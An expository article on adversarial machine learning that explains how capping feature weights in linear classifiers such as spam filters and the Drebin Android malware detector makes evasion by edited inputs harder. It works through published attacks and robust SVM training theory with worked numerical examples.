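# Limiting feature weights to protect linear classifiers against manipulated inputs

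## Linear classifiers and attackers who edit their inputs

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each of an input's features by a fixed number, its weight, and adding up the results. Engineers use such classifiers to filter spam and detect malicious software, partly because they run fast enough for a phone and partly because a person can see which features drove a decision. Some weights can be much larger than others, and an attacker who wants to get a malicious input past the classifier gains most by editing the features with the largest weights. Limiting the weights defends against this by preventing any single edit from changing the total much. The attacker then has to make more edits, and each extra edit risks spoiling the message or breaking the program.

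### From a message to a decision

The classifier works on a list of numbers computed from the email. In a simple spam filter, each feature stands for one word and equals 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if it does not. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) uses Drebin as its test case, a malware detector that runs on Android phones and represents apps in much the same way. Drebin reads an app's manifest (the file that declares its components and the permissions it requests) and its compiled code without running the app. It collects text strings from both, such as a permission to send text messages, the name of a system call that returns the device's identity, or a network address. Each string is a feature with a value of 1 or 0. The researchers' collection of apps yielded more than a million strings, and they kept the 10,000 that best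 separated malware from harmless apps.

Write $x$ for the list of $d$ features and $w$ for the list of weights. The score is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant that sets how much evidence the classifier requires. It flags the input as malicious when the score is zero or more. A word with a positive weight counts as evidence of spam, and a word with a negative weight counts as evidence of legitimate mail.

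A support vector machine (SVM), the kind of linear classifier in Drebin, gets its weights from labelled examples. Give each training example $x_i$ a label $y_i$, +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless. The product $y_i f(x_i)$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. Training then consists of solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} w_j^2 \; + \; C\sum_{i} \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

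The second sum is the training error, which adds up the hinge loss for each training example. A spam message with a score of 1.8 has a hinge loss of zero. One with a score of 0.4 is on the right side but still has a loss of 0.6, and one with a score of −0.7 has a loss of 1.7. The SVM therefore favours weights that classify the examples correctly by a margin.

The first sum is the regulariser, a penalty on the weights. It is usually there to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and the constant $C$ sets how much training error counts relative to it. Because the penalty squares each weight, it favours spreading weight across features. A single weight of 2 adds 2 to the penalty, while four weights of 0.5, with the same total, add only 0.5. But if one word separates spam from legitimate mail far better than any other, the reduction in hinge loss from putting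 a large weight on that word can easily outweigh the added penalty.

### Three ways to measure a vector

The choice of regulariser determines which weights receive a small penalty, and the usual choices differ in how they measure the size of a vector. For the vector (3, −4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4. The standard SVM penalises the square of the ℓ2 norm of $w$. A cap on the absolute value of every weight is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm.

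The same norms also measure how much an attacker changes an input. Suppose the features count how often each word occurs, and a spammer adds three occurrences of one word, removes four of another and leaves a third word alone. This edit is the vector (3, −4, 0), and its ℓ1 norm is 7, the total number of occurrences added or removed. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the ℓ1 norm is the number of features the attacker has changed.

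The right norm for measuring edits depends on which kinds of changes the attacker wants to avoid. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sparse attacks, which change few features, each possibly by a lot, from dense attacks, which change many features a little. Spammers usually want to alter as few words as possible, so their attacks are sparse. Someone disguising a photograph may prefer changing every pixel a little, which slightly blurs the picture, to changing a few pixels drastically, which leaves visible specks. Capping the weights is a defence against sparse attacks.

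### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker edits a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it harmless, without changing the classifier itself. The attacker looks for the edited version with the lowest possible score, within some limit on the changes. The edited version must still serve the attacker's purpose, so a spam message has to stay readable and a malicious app has to run without crashing.

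In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, describe manipulation of training data as "causative" and exploitation of the finished classifier as "exploratory". The US standards institute NIST (2025) likewise classifies attacks partly by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they happen. The case for limiting weights concerns evasion, specifically how much an attacker can gain by editing an input after the classifier has learned its weights from honest data.

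### Good words

The classic demonstration of evasion against linear classifiers comes from spam filtering. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it delivered. The added words are ones the filter associates with legitimate mail. The spammer can work them into plausible text without changing the sales pitch.

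They attacked two filters, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate, with just under 290,000 features. The naive Bayes filter calculates each word's weight separately, from the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. A rare word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail gets a weight of about −2.3. The maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which is the same as logistic regression when there are two classes, fits all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. When both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, maxent let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

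Raw weights from two filters are not comparable, since multiplying every weight and the constant by the same positive number changes no decision. Lowd and Meek therefore rescaled each filter so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. On this scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maxent filter, which was the more accurate of the two. A single word could thus provide nearly two thirds of the reduction in score needed to get half of the blocked spam past the maxent filter.

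The spammer still has to find that word, and without access to the filter, he can only guess. Random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. The most common English words did better, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the text collection that supplied the list. Ranking words by how much more frequent they were in ordinary English than in spam worked better still, and anyone can collect both kinds of text. With the best text collection for each filter, this method needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. But a spammer who gets no feedback cannot tell which collection suits the filter, and the news articles that gave the 112-word result required 735 words against maxent.

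A spammer who has an account behind the filter can do much better by sending test messages. The spammer starts with a legitimate message that gets through and a spam message that does not, and turns the first into the second one word at a time, removing words and then adding them, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold. Next the spammer adds dictionary words, one by one, to the version that is only just blocked. Any word that gets it delivered has a negative weight. Lowd and Meek's "first-N" attack stops once it has found enough of these words. Their "best-N" attack continues searching for the strongest ones by adding a spam word to the barely blocked message and checking which of them still get it delivered.

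The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Maxent is slightly harder to fool than the other filter when a spammer has to guess, but much easier when the spammer can test messages against it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to maxent's larger weights, which help only a spammer who can find them. Nearly 69,000 test messages is a small number for a spammer who plans to send ten million emails.

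In the part of the experiment that mattered most for later work, Lowd and Meek retrained maxent with a heavier penalty on squared weights. Every attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, even though nobody had designed the filter to resist attacks. The new filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

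They recommended frequent retraining. When the spammer could add up to 100 words from a first-N list, the original maxent filter let through 99.76% of the spam it had previously blocked. After retraining on messages that contained such words, it blocked about as much as before the attack. But retraining works only after someone has collected examples of the attack, and only if the defender retrains before the spammer moves to a new word list. As Demontis and colleagues point out in the Android study, an attacker may also be able to poison the training data if a system periodically retrains on data from its own operation.

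*Adversarial Learning*, a companion study by Lowd and Meek from the same year, gives the geometric reason why large weights are a liability. They considered features that can take any value, with a cost proportional to how far the attacker moves each one. The lowest-cost way past a linear classifier is to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. With 0/1 features, one change may not be enough, but they gave a procedure that uses test messages to find a set of changes less than twice as large as the smallest that works.

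### Who proposed spreading the weight

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) addressed large weights for a different reason, which was that informative features may disappear after training. A word such as "hurricane" can mark spam for one season and then stop appearing in it, and a camera's pixels can die. To discourage an SVM-like classifier from relying heavily on any one feature, they trained it to minimise the hinge loss after the most damaging deletion of up to $K$ features from each training example. Their model treats deletion as setting a feature to zero, so it covers spammers who misspell incriminating words but not those who add words typical of legitimate email.

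In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed evening out weights specifically to frustrate attackers. They reasoned that an attacker has to change more features when none has an outstandingly large weight. Biggio, Fumera and Roli pursued the same idea in 2010 by averaging many classifiers. Experiments supported the idea, but nobody had specified when even weights were the right choice or exactly what "even" should mean.

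In the paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues called the earlier criteria heuristic and looked for a firmer basis in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that chooses the solution whose worst case is least bad. They used an existing theorem that links each regulariser to a particular kind of disturbance of the training data. For a sparse attacker, whose changes to the input are measured by the ℓ1 norm, the matching regulariser is the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest weight. The Android study applied this result in a training method called Sec-SVM, which sets an upper and a lower limit on every weight of an SVM.

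### Two filters and one message

Two invented spam filters illustrate the effect of a cap on weights. Both use the same eight words and the same constant, $b = -0.2$. The uneven filter's largest absolute weight is 2.5, while every weight in the even filter has an absolute value of 0.5. These maxima match the average largest weights that Demontis and colleagues measured on Android apps for an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, respectively.

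| Word | In the message? | Uneven filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | yes | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| winner | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| free | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| offer | yes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| meeting | no | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| attached | no | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| thanks | no | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Tuesday | no | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The spam message contains the first four words and none of the others. Their weights add up to 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.0 in the uneven filter and 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 in the even one. With the constant included, the message scores 1.8 in both filters, and both flag it. A spammer who wants to leave the sales pitch intact can only add words from the lower half of the table. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.5 in the uneven filter and by 0.5 in the even one.

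## Calculating how much a few edits can gain

The simplest attacker to analyse knows every weight and can flip up to $K$ features of any kind, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, without affecting the others. Few real attackers have this much knowledge and freedom. In the Android study, Demontis and colleagues thought it unlikely that an attacker would know a detector's trained weights, but they used this case as the worst one a defender could face. An attacker who has to guess some of the weights, or who cannot make some of the edits, needs at least as many flips to get the same message through.

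### The best edits for a given budget

Removing a word from the message lowers the score by that word's weight, so it helps the spammer only if the weight is positive. Adding a word helps only if its weight is negative. Either way, a useful flip of feature $j$ lowers the score by $|w_j|$.

Since the score is a sum, these reductions add up. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the spammer has also removed "pills". The best attack is therefore to make the $K$ useful flips with the largest absolute weights.

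Write $|w_{(1)}|$ for the largest absolute weight, $|w_{(2)}|$ for the second largest, and so on. If $x'$ is the message after $K$ flips and $c$ is the cap, then

$$f(x) - f(x') \;\le\; |w_{(1)}| + |w_{(2)}| + \dots + |w_{(K)}| \;\le\; K\,\|w\|_\infty \;\le\; Kc.$$

The spammer can lower the score by the full sum of the $K$ largest weights only if flipping each of those features lowers the score. If the largest weight belongs to a harmless word already in the message, the spammer has to skip it, and the score falls by less. The second inequality replaces each of the $K$ weights with the largest one. This makes no difference when they are all the same size, but it greatly overstates the spammer's gain when one weight is much larger than the others.

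Demontis and colleagues attacked their malware detectors in this way. Their program went down the sorted list, changing a 1 to a 0 where the weight was positive and a 0 to a 1 where it was negative, until it had used up its budget. The only restriction was that it never removed strings from an app's manifest, because an app may stop working without them. Globerson and Roweis had already worked out the deletion half of this attack. In their model, the most damaging deletion of $K$ features removes those with the largest values of $y\,w_jx_j$, the features that contribute most to the example's margin.

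Sorting works this well only because the classifier is linear. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one flip can depend on which others the attacker has made. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that the number of queries needed to check every small combination of changes may then grow exponentially with the number of features. They instead try the features with the largest gradient first, one at a time, and keep the change that helps most. For a linear classifier the gradient is $w$ for every message, so this shortcut produces the same sorted list.

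### A minimum number of edits

The filter flags a message whose score is zero or more, so the spammer has to push the score below zero. Since $K$ edits lower it by at most $Kc$, the attack can succeed only if $Kc$ is greater than $f(x)$, or

$$K > \frac{f(x)}{c}.$$

The example spam message scored 1.8 in both invented filters. Dividing that score by the largest absolute weight gives 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72 for the uneven filter, which guarantees only that the spammer needs at least one edit. For the even filter, the ratio is 1.8 / 0.5 = 3.6, so the spammer needs at least four edits. The table shows the best attack on each filter when the spammer can both add and remove words.

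| Edits | Best next edit, uneven filter | Score, uneven filter | Score, even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | add "meeting" | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | remove "pills" | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | add "attached" | −2.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | remove "winner" | −3.0 | −0.2 |

In the even filter, the spammer's choice of words doesn't matter, because every useful flip changes the score by 0.5. Demontis and colleagues also tested a classifier that averages 50 SVMs, and its largest weight was about 1. A message that this classifier scored at 1.8 would need at least two edits to get past it.

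The spammer can need more edits than the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the weight of "meeting" in the uneven filter were −0.5 instead of −2.5. The message would still score 1.8, because it does not contain the word, and the largest weight would now be the 1.2 for "pills". Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the spammer needs at least two edits. But the two best edits, removing "pills" and adding "attached", lower the score by 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, to exactly zero, and the filter still flags the message at zero, so the spammer needs a third. Adding up the sorted weights gives the correct count of three, while dividing by the largest weight gives only two because it counts every edit as lowering the score by 1.2, even though the spammer can remove "pills" only once.

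Both calculations concern a single message. Zhang and colleagues describe a whole filter with a measure called hardness of evasion. For yes/no features, it is the smallest number of edits that gets a malicious input through, averaged over all malicious inputs. This average can be high even when many inputs are easy to get through. With a cap of 0.5, a message that scores 0.3 may need only one edit, while one that scores 3.3 needs at least seven. If half of the spam is of each kind, the average is at least four, yet a spammer who makes one edit to every message may get half of them delivered.

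Real attackers may also make more edits than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who has no access to the real classifier and trains a substitute on similar data. A message that barely gets past the substitute may well fail against the real classifier, so the attacker is safer spending the whole budget on lowering the substitute's score as far as possible. Against a linear substitute, the procedure is the same as before, except that the attacker continues down the sorted list after the score drops below zero.

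### The distance to the decision boundary

The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. This boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, with more. The score divided by the largest weight is the ℓ1 distance from the message to this boundary.

To see why, drop the restriction to yes/no features for a moment and let the attacker change each feature by any amount. Write $r$ for the vector of changes. Reaching the boundary takes a change in score of $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. But no change in score can exceed the sum of the products $|w_j||r_j|$, and none of the weights in that sum is larger than $\|w\|_\infty$. Therefore

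$$|f(x)| = |w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_\infty \|r\|_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|r\|_1 \ge \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_\infty}.$$

The attacker can reach this minimum by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The distance is therefore exactly $|f(x)|/\|w\|_\infty$.

The formula is one case of a general rule. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses an explicit formula, valid for any norm, for the nearest point on a plane. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the corresponding distance to the region on the other side of the boundary. Both divide the score by the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest change in score that an attacker can cause with an input change of size one. If size is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into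 the feature with the largest weight. The dual norm is therefore ‖w‖∞, the same norm that robust training penalises against a sparse attacker.

Suppose a spam filter has two features that count how often two words occur. Their weights are 2 and 1, and a message scores 4. The spammer can bring the score to the boundary at 0 by lowering the first count by 2 or the second by 4. Lowering the first by 1 and the second by 2 also works, for a total change of 3. The smallest total change is 2, which is the score divided by the larger weight.

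On a graph with one word count on each axis, the points within a given ℓ1 distance of the message form a diamond, with its corners directly above, below, left and right of the message. As the diamond grows, a corner touches the sloping boundary first. Moving from the centre to a corner changes only one feature, so the smallest attack under the ℓ1 norm edits a single word. Under the Euclidean norm, the diamond becomes a circle, which first touches the boundary where the first count has fallen by 1.6 and the second by 0.8, a distance of about 1.8. If the two weights had the same absolute value, the boundary would run parallel to one side of the diamond and touch the whole side at once, so the spammer would gain nothing by concentrating on one word.

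For yes/no features, the distance must be rounded up to get the number of edits, because a spammer can't add part of a word. The message is 0.72 from the uneven filter's boundary, so crossing it takes one edit. It is 3.6 from the even filter's boundary, so crossing that one takes four. This conversion assumes that each edit changes a feature by at most 1. If a feature has no upper limit, one edit can change the score by any amount, and *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) notes that every linear classifier fails against an attacker who can set a few features to arbitrary values.

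### Smaller weights that protect nothing

Shrinking the largest weight does not necessarily make a filter safer. Dividing all the weights of the uneven filter and its constant by five lowers the largest absolute weight from 2.5 to 0.5, the same as in the even filter. But the message's score also falls, from 1.8 to 0.36, so adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.14 and this one edit still gets the message delivered. Rescaling changes none of the filter's decisions, and it leaves the ratio of the score to the largest weight at 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72.

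A large weight is therefore dangerous only if it is large relative to the scores. Someone comparing two filters should compute $f(x)/\|w\|_\infty$ for every spam message each filter catches and look at the whole range of values.

The position of the boundary does not determine the scale of the weights. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, describes the usual convention of rescaling the classifier so that the training example nearest to the boundary scores 1 or −1. The distance from that example to the boundary is then 1 divided by a norm of the weights, so a smaller norm means a larger distance.

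In an SVM, the hinge loss has a similar effect. The original uneven filter has no loss on the spam message, but dividing all its weights by five raises the loss to 0.64. Over thousands of training examples, such losses add up to a large training error. Training an SVM with a cap therefore strongly favors keeping the margins up by giving more weight to features that previously had little.

If training gives an example a margin of at least 1, the attacker needs more than $1/c$ edits to get it misclassified. That means at least three edits with a cap of 0.5, and at least eleven with a cap of 0.1. But SVM training doesn't guarantee a margin of 1 on every example, and new messages can score lower than those in the training data.

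A tighter cap does not always help. Every weight in the even filter is already at the limit of 0.5, so if the defender lowers the cap to 0.25, the filter has no unused words to shift weight to. Halving all eight weights and the constant lowers the message's score to 0.9. Since 0.9 / 0.25 is still 3.6, the spammer still needs four edits, but the hinge loss on this message rises from 0 to 0.1. A cap makes a filter harder to evade by spreading the weight over more features, so tightening it stops helping once the filter has no more informative features to use.

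### Why even weights are not enough

In their paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights with

$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}.$$

A filter's evenness is its average absolute weight divided by its largest absolute weight. It equals 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and $1/d$ when only one of the $d$ weights is nonzero. The absolute weights of the uneven filter add up to 5.5, so its evenness is 5.5 / (8 × 2.5) = 0.275. The even filter has an evenness of 1.

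Dividing all the weights by five leaves $E$ unchanged because $E$ is a ratio, so using it avoids the mistake of judging a filter by its largest weight. But the number of edits needed also depends on the constant $b$ and the message, and $E$ includes neither. Suppose the constant in the even filter were −1.9 instead of −0.2. The evenness would still be 1, but the spam message would score 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, and adding any one of the four harmless words would lower the score to −0.4.

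Rewriting the ℓ1 distance shows what is missing:

$$\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_\infty} = d \times E \times \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}.$$

The last factor is the score as a fraction of the total absolute weight. For the original even filter, this fraction is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45, which gives a distance of 8 × 1 × 0.45 = 3.6. With the new constant, the fraction is 0.025 and the distance drops to 0.2. Even weights are an advantage when two filters have the same number of features and give the message the same share of their total weight, but otherwise they guarantee nothing about the number of edits.

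Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, constructed a task on which a classifier that gives every pixel the same weight makes no mistakes but is very easy to fool. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. The task adds a small amount $a$ to every pixel if the line is vertical and subtracts $a$ if it is horizontal. Because the classifier's weights are all equal, its output doesn't depend on the line's direction. It classifies every image correctly by adding up the total brightness.

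In images of five by five pixels with $a$ = 0.02, where the line is 1 unit brighter than the background, each weight is 0.2 and every image with a vertical line scores 0.1. Darkening a single pixel by slightly more than 0.5 changes the decision. So does darkening all 25 pixels by slightly more than 0.02, which a person would hardly notice. Making $a$ smaller can bring the images arbitrarily close to the boundary, while $E$ stays at 1 and the classifier still makes no mistakes.

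No other choice of weights would solve this. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, among linear classifiers that get all these images right, this one has the largest average Euclidean distance to the boundary. For any linear classifier that makes no errors on equal numbers of examples from the two classes, the data limit this average to at most half the distance between the average examples of the two classes.

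Their argument also applies to the ℓ1 norm. For yes/no features, the average ℓ1 distance can be at most half the sum, over all words, of the difference between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. If twenty words differ by 30 percentage points each and all the others are equally common in both, the limit is 20 × 0.3 / 2 = 3. Capping the weights can help a filter approach that limit, but exceeding it requires better features.

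There is also more than one reasonable way to define evenness. Zhang and colleagues describe an older formula, which looks at the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the top feature, the top two, the top three and so on:

$$E_{\text{old}} = \frac{2}{d-1}\left[d - \sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(k)}|}{\|w\|_1}\right].$$

It runs from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal in absolute value. The two measures can rank filters differently. For example, suppose one filter has a single weight of 2 and seven of 1, and another has four weights of 1 and four of 0.2. The newer measure gives 0.56 for the first and 0.60 for the second, while the older gives 0.89 and 0.62. A single outlying weight lowers the newer measure sharply, which matters a great deal if the attacker needs one edit and much less if the attacker needs six.

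### When the attacker can only add

Both measures also count weights that an attacker may be unable to exploit. In the paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues tested detectors of malicious PDF files, in which the features count how often certain keywords occur. An attacker can easily insert keywords, but removing one may break the file, so the simulated attacks only increased the counts. An SVM whose penalty combined the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms withstood the attacks better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. The researchers attributed the mismatch to $E$ allowing for changes in both directions.

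An attacker who can only add features gains nothing from positive weights. Only negative weights help, and only those of words that the message does not yet contain. If $a$ is now the largest absolute value among these negative weights, the guarantee becomes

$$K > \frac{f(x)}{a}.$$

If the even filter is changed to give "pills" a weight of 1.4 and the other three spam words 0.2 each, the four weights still add up to 2.0 and the message still scores 1.8, but evenness falls from 1 to 0.36. A spammer who can remove words then needs two edits, removing "pills" and adding one harmless word, to bring the score to −0.1. A spammer who wants to keep the sales pitch can only add harmless words, and still needs four edits because those words still have weights of −0.5.

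Sometimes adding words cannot work. If "meeting" has a weight of −0.5 in the uneven filter, the four harmless words together lower the score by only 1.5, so the message still scores 0.3 after the spammer adds all of them. With a real filter's vocabulary, the spammer is unlikely to run out of harmless words so soon, but if no weight is negative, adding words will never lower the score.

In the Android study, Sec-SVM gave larger absolute weights to strings typical of malware than to strings typical of harmless apps, so the best attack on it mostly removed strings, whereas attacks on the ordinary SVM mostly added them. The weight limits that Demontis and colleagues tried for Sec-SVM included an upper limit of 0.5 and a lower limit of −0.1. With those two limits, an attacker who can remove strings would need at least four edits to get an app with a score of 1.8 past the detector, while an attacker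 who can only add strings would need at least 19.

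## How limits on weights follow from robust SVM training

So far, the attacker has targeted a filter that is already trained. Robust training accounts for attacks while choosing the weights. For each candidate set of weights, it calculates the training error after an attacker has made the worst permitted changes to the training examples, then chooses the weights with the lowest error. This calculation explains why a penalty on the largest weight defends well against a sparse attacker.

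### The worst move against one example

Take a training example $x$ with label $y$, and let the attacker add any vector $r$ whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$. The margin changes from $y f(x)$ to $y f(x) + y\,w\cdot r$. The dual norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$, is the largest change in score that one unit of budget can buy. The attacker can therefore lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and no further. The hinge loss never falls when the margin falls, so the lowest margin gives the highest loss:

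$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x+r)) \;=\; \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $r$, so a training program can compute a norm of the weights instead of searching for the worst move. Which norm it computes depends on how the attacker's budget works. The last two columns of the table give that norm for the two invented spam filters.

| Attacker's budget | Worst move | Norm of the weights | Uneven filter | Even filter |
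|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight | ℓ∞ | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | a change to each feature in proportion to its weight | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| ℓ∞ | a change of ε to every feature | ℓ1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 1 can raise the uneven filter's hinge loss on the example spam message to 1.7, but the even filter's loss stays at zero.

In the paper on sparsity, Demontis and colleagues matched the "infinity-norm" SVM with the ℓ1 attacker, the standard SVM with the ℓ2 attacker and the "1-norm" SVM with the ℓ∞ attacker. The ℓ1 penalty of the 1-norm SVM tends to set many weights to zero, so the classifier relies on a few features, which helps an attacker who can change only a few.

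### One budget for the whole training set

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the theorem behind this matching. They imagine an attacker with a single budget $T$ for all $n$ training examples, who can divide it among them freely. If $r_i$ is the change to example $i$, the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most $T$. Suppose also that the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right. Then for every choice of $w$ and $b$,

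$$\max_{\|r_1\|+\dots+\|r_n\|\le T}\ \sum_{i}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i+r_i)) \;=\; T\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)).$$

The left side is the error of an SVM with no regulariser after the attack. The right side is the error without the attack, plus a penalty on the weights. The two sides are equal for all weights, so the same weights minimise both. Training an SVM with a norm penalty on non-separable data therefore also minimises its error after this attack.

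The proof first shows that the attacker can't raise the total hinge loss by more than the penalty, $T\|w\|_*$. A change $r_i$ lowers an example's margin by at most $\|r_i\|\|w\|_*$, and the example's hinge loss rises by at most as much as its margin falls. Summing over all the examples gives the bound.

The attacker can also raise the total loss by exactly $T\|w\|_*$. Since the data are non-separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example already has a positive hinge loss, so any further drop in its margin raises the loss by the same amount. The attacker achieves the full increase by using the whole budget on this example.

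The equation above is a corollary of the paper's Theorem 3, which also covers other ways of dividing the budget. The theorem requires that the attacker can spend the whole budget on any one example and gains nothing extra by splitting it. The penalty is therefore the same for an attacker who can change only one example, by up to $T$, and for one who can move a single example by $T$ but can move two by only $T/4$ each when splitting the budget evenly. Any other penalty, such as the squared ℓ2 norm of a standard SVM, can also be added to both sides of the equation.

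The theorem also requires the permitted changes to be symmetric, so that the attacker can raise a score as much as lower it. A spammer who can add words but not remove them doesn't meet this condition. Adding words to spam lowers its score only through negative weights, and adding them to legitimate mail would raise its score only through positive ones, so no single norm of the weights measures the damage in both cases.

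The theorem also shows how an SVM's parameter $C$ determines the attacker's budget. The infinity-norm SVM minimises $\|w\|_\infty$ plus $C$ times the total hinge loss. Dividing this objective by $C$ leaves the optimal weights unchanged and gives the right side of the equation with $T = 1/C$. If $C$ is 0.1, the imagined attacker can therefore make up to ten word changes in the entire training set.

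For a standard SVM the translation is less direct, because its penalty is the square of the norm. Xu and colleagues point out that the squared and unsquared versions are equivalent once the trade-off constant is adjusted to suit the data. Every hard cap on the weights likewise corresponds to some value of $T$, but finding that value requires solving the training problem.

### Training data without mistakes

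If every margin is above 1, the attacker has to use part of the budget before the hinge loss rises. The penalty is then larger than the increase in loss the attacker can cause, and the two kinds of training can lead to different weights.

Suppose the training set has one feature and two messages, a spam message in which the feature equals 2 and a legitimate one in which it equals −2. Let $b$ be zero and the attacker's budget be 1. For a positive weight $w$, both margins are $2w$. The regularised SVM minimises $w + 2\max(0, 1-2w)$, so its best weight is 0.5, where both margins equal 1. Without a regulariser, robust training reaches zero loss at any weight of 1 or more, because the attacker can reduce each margin by at most $w$, which leaves at least 1. Robust training on its own therefore puts no upper limit on the weight.

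If we add a second spam message whose feature also equals −2, no classifier can get both this message and the legitimate one right. At a weight of 1, the new message has a margin of −2 and a loss of 3, and the attacker can raise the loss to 4 by using the whole budget on it. That loss of 4 equals the ordinary loss of 3 plus a penalty of 1.

Demontis and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions mild and easy to verify in practice. That is doubtful for data with more features than examples, because a hyperplane can often separate such data perfectly, which the theorem assumes is impossible. Their experiment on handwritten digits had 784 pixels per image and only 500 training images. Xu and colleagues note that the training data are always separable for some popular nonlinear SVMs, which first transform each input into a much larger set of features. Only the second half of the proof fails when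 the data are separable. The penalty is still an upper limit on the damage, though it may overestimate it.

### An attacker for every message

Real spammers don't draw on a common budget. Each spam message comes with its own attacker, who can make a certain number of changes to it whatever happens to the others. The training error to minimise is then the sum of the worst-case losses,

$$\sum_{i}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*).$$

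Here the norm of the weights is inside the hinge, while in the theorem it is outside. A message whose margin is at least $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ therefore adds nothing to the per-example loss, but the theorem's objective still penalizes the weights even if every message has a margin that large.

An inequality connects the two. For any number $a$ and any $p \ge 0$, $\max(0, a+p)$ is at most $\max(0,a)+p$. Applying this to each of the $n$ examples gives

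$$\sum_{i}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*) \;\le\; n\varepsilon\|w\|_* + \sum_{i}\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)).$$

An SVM with a penalty coefficient of $n\varepsilon$ therefore minimises an upper bound on the per-example robust loss. The bound is exact if no margin exceeds 1, but can otherwise be so loose that lowering it raises the robust loss. Suppose 1,000 training messages all score 1.8 in the even filter, and each attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1. The attack lowers each score by 0.5, to 1.3, so the robust loss is zero, but the bound is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Halving all the weights and the constant lowers the bound to 350 but raises the robust loss from 0 to 350, because each message now scores 0.9 before the attack and 0.65 after it.

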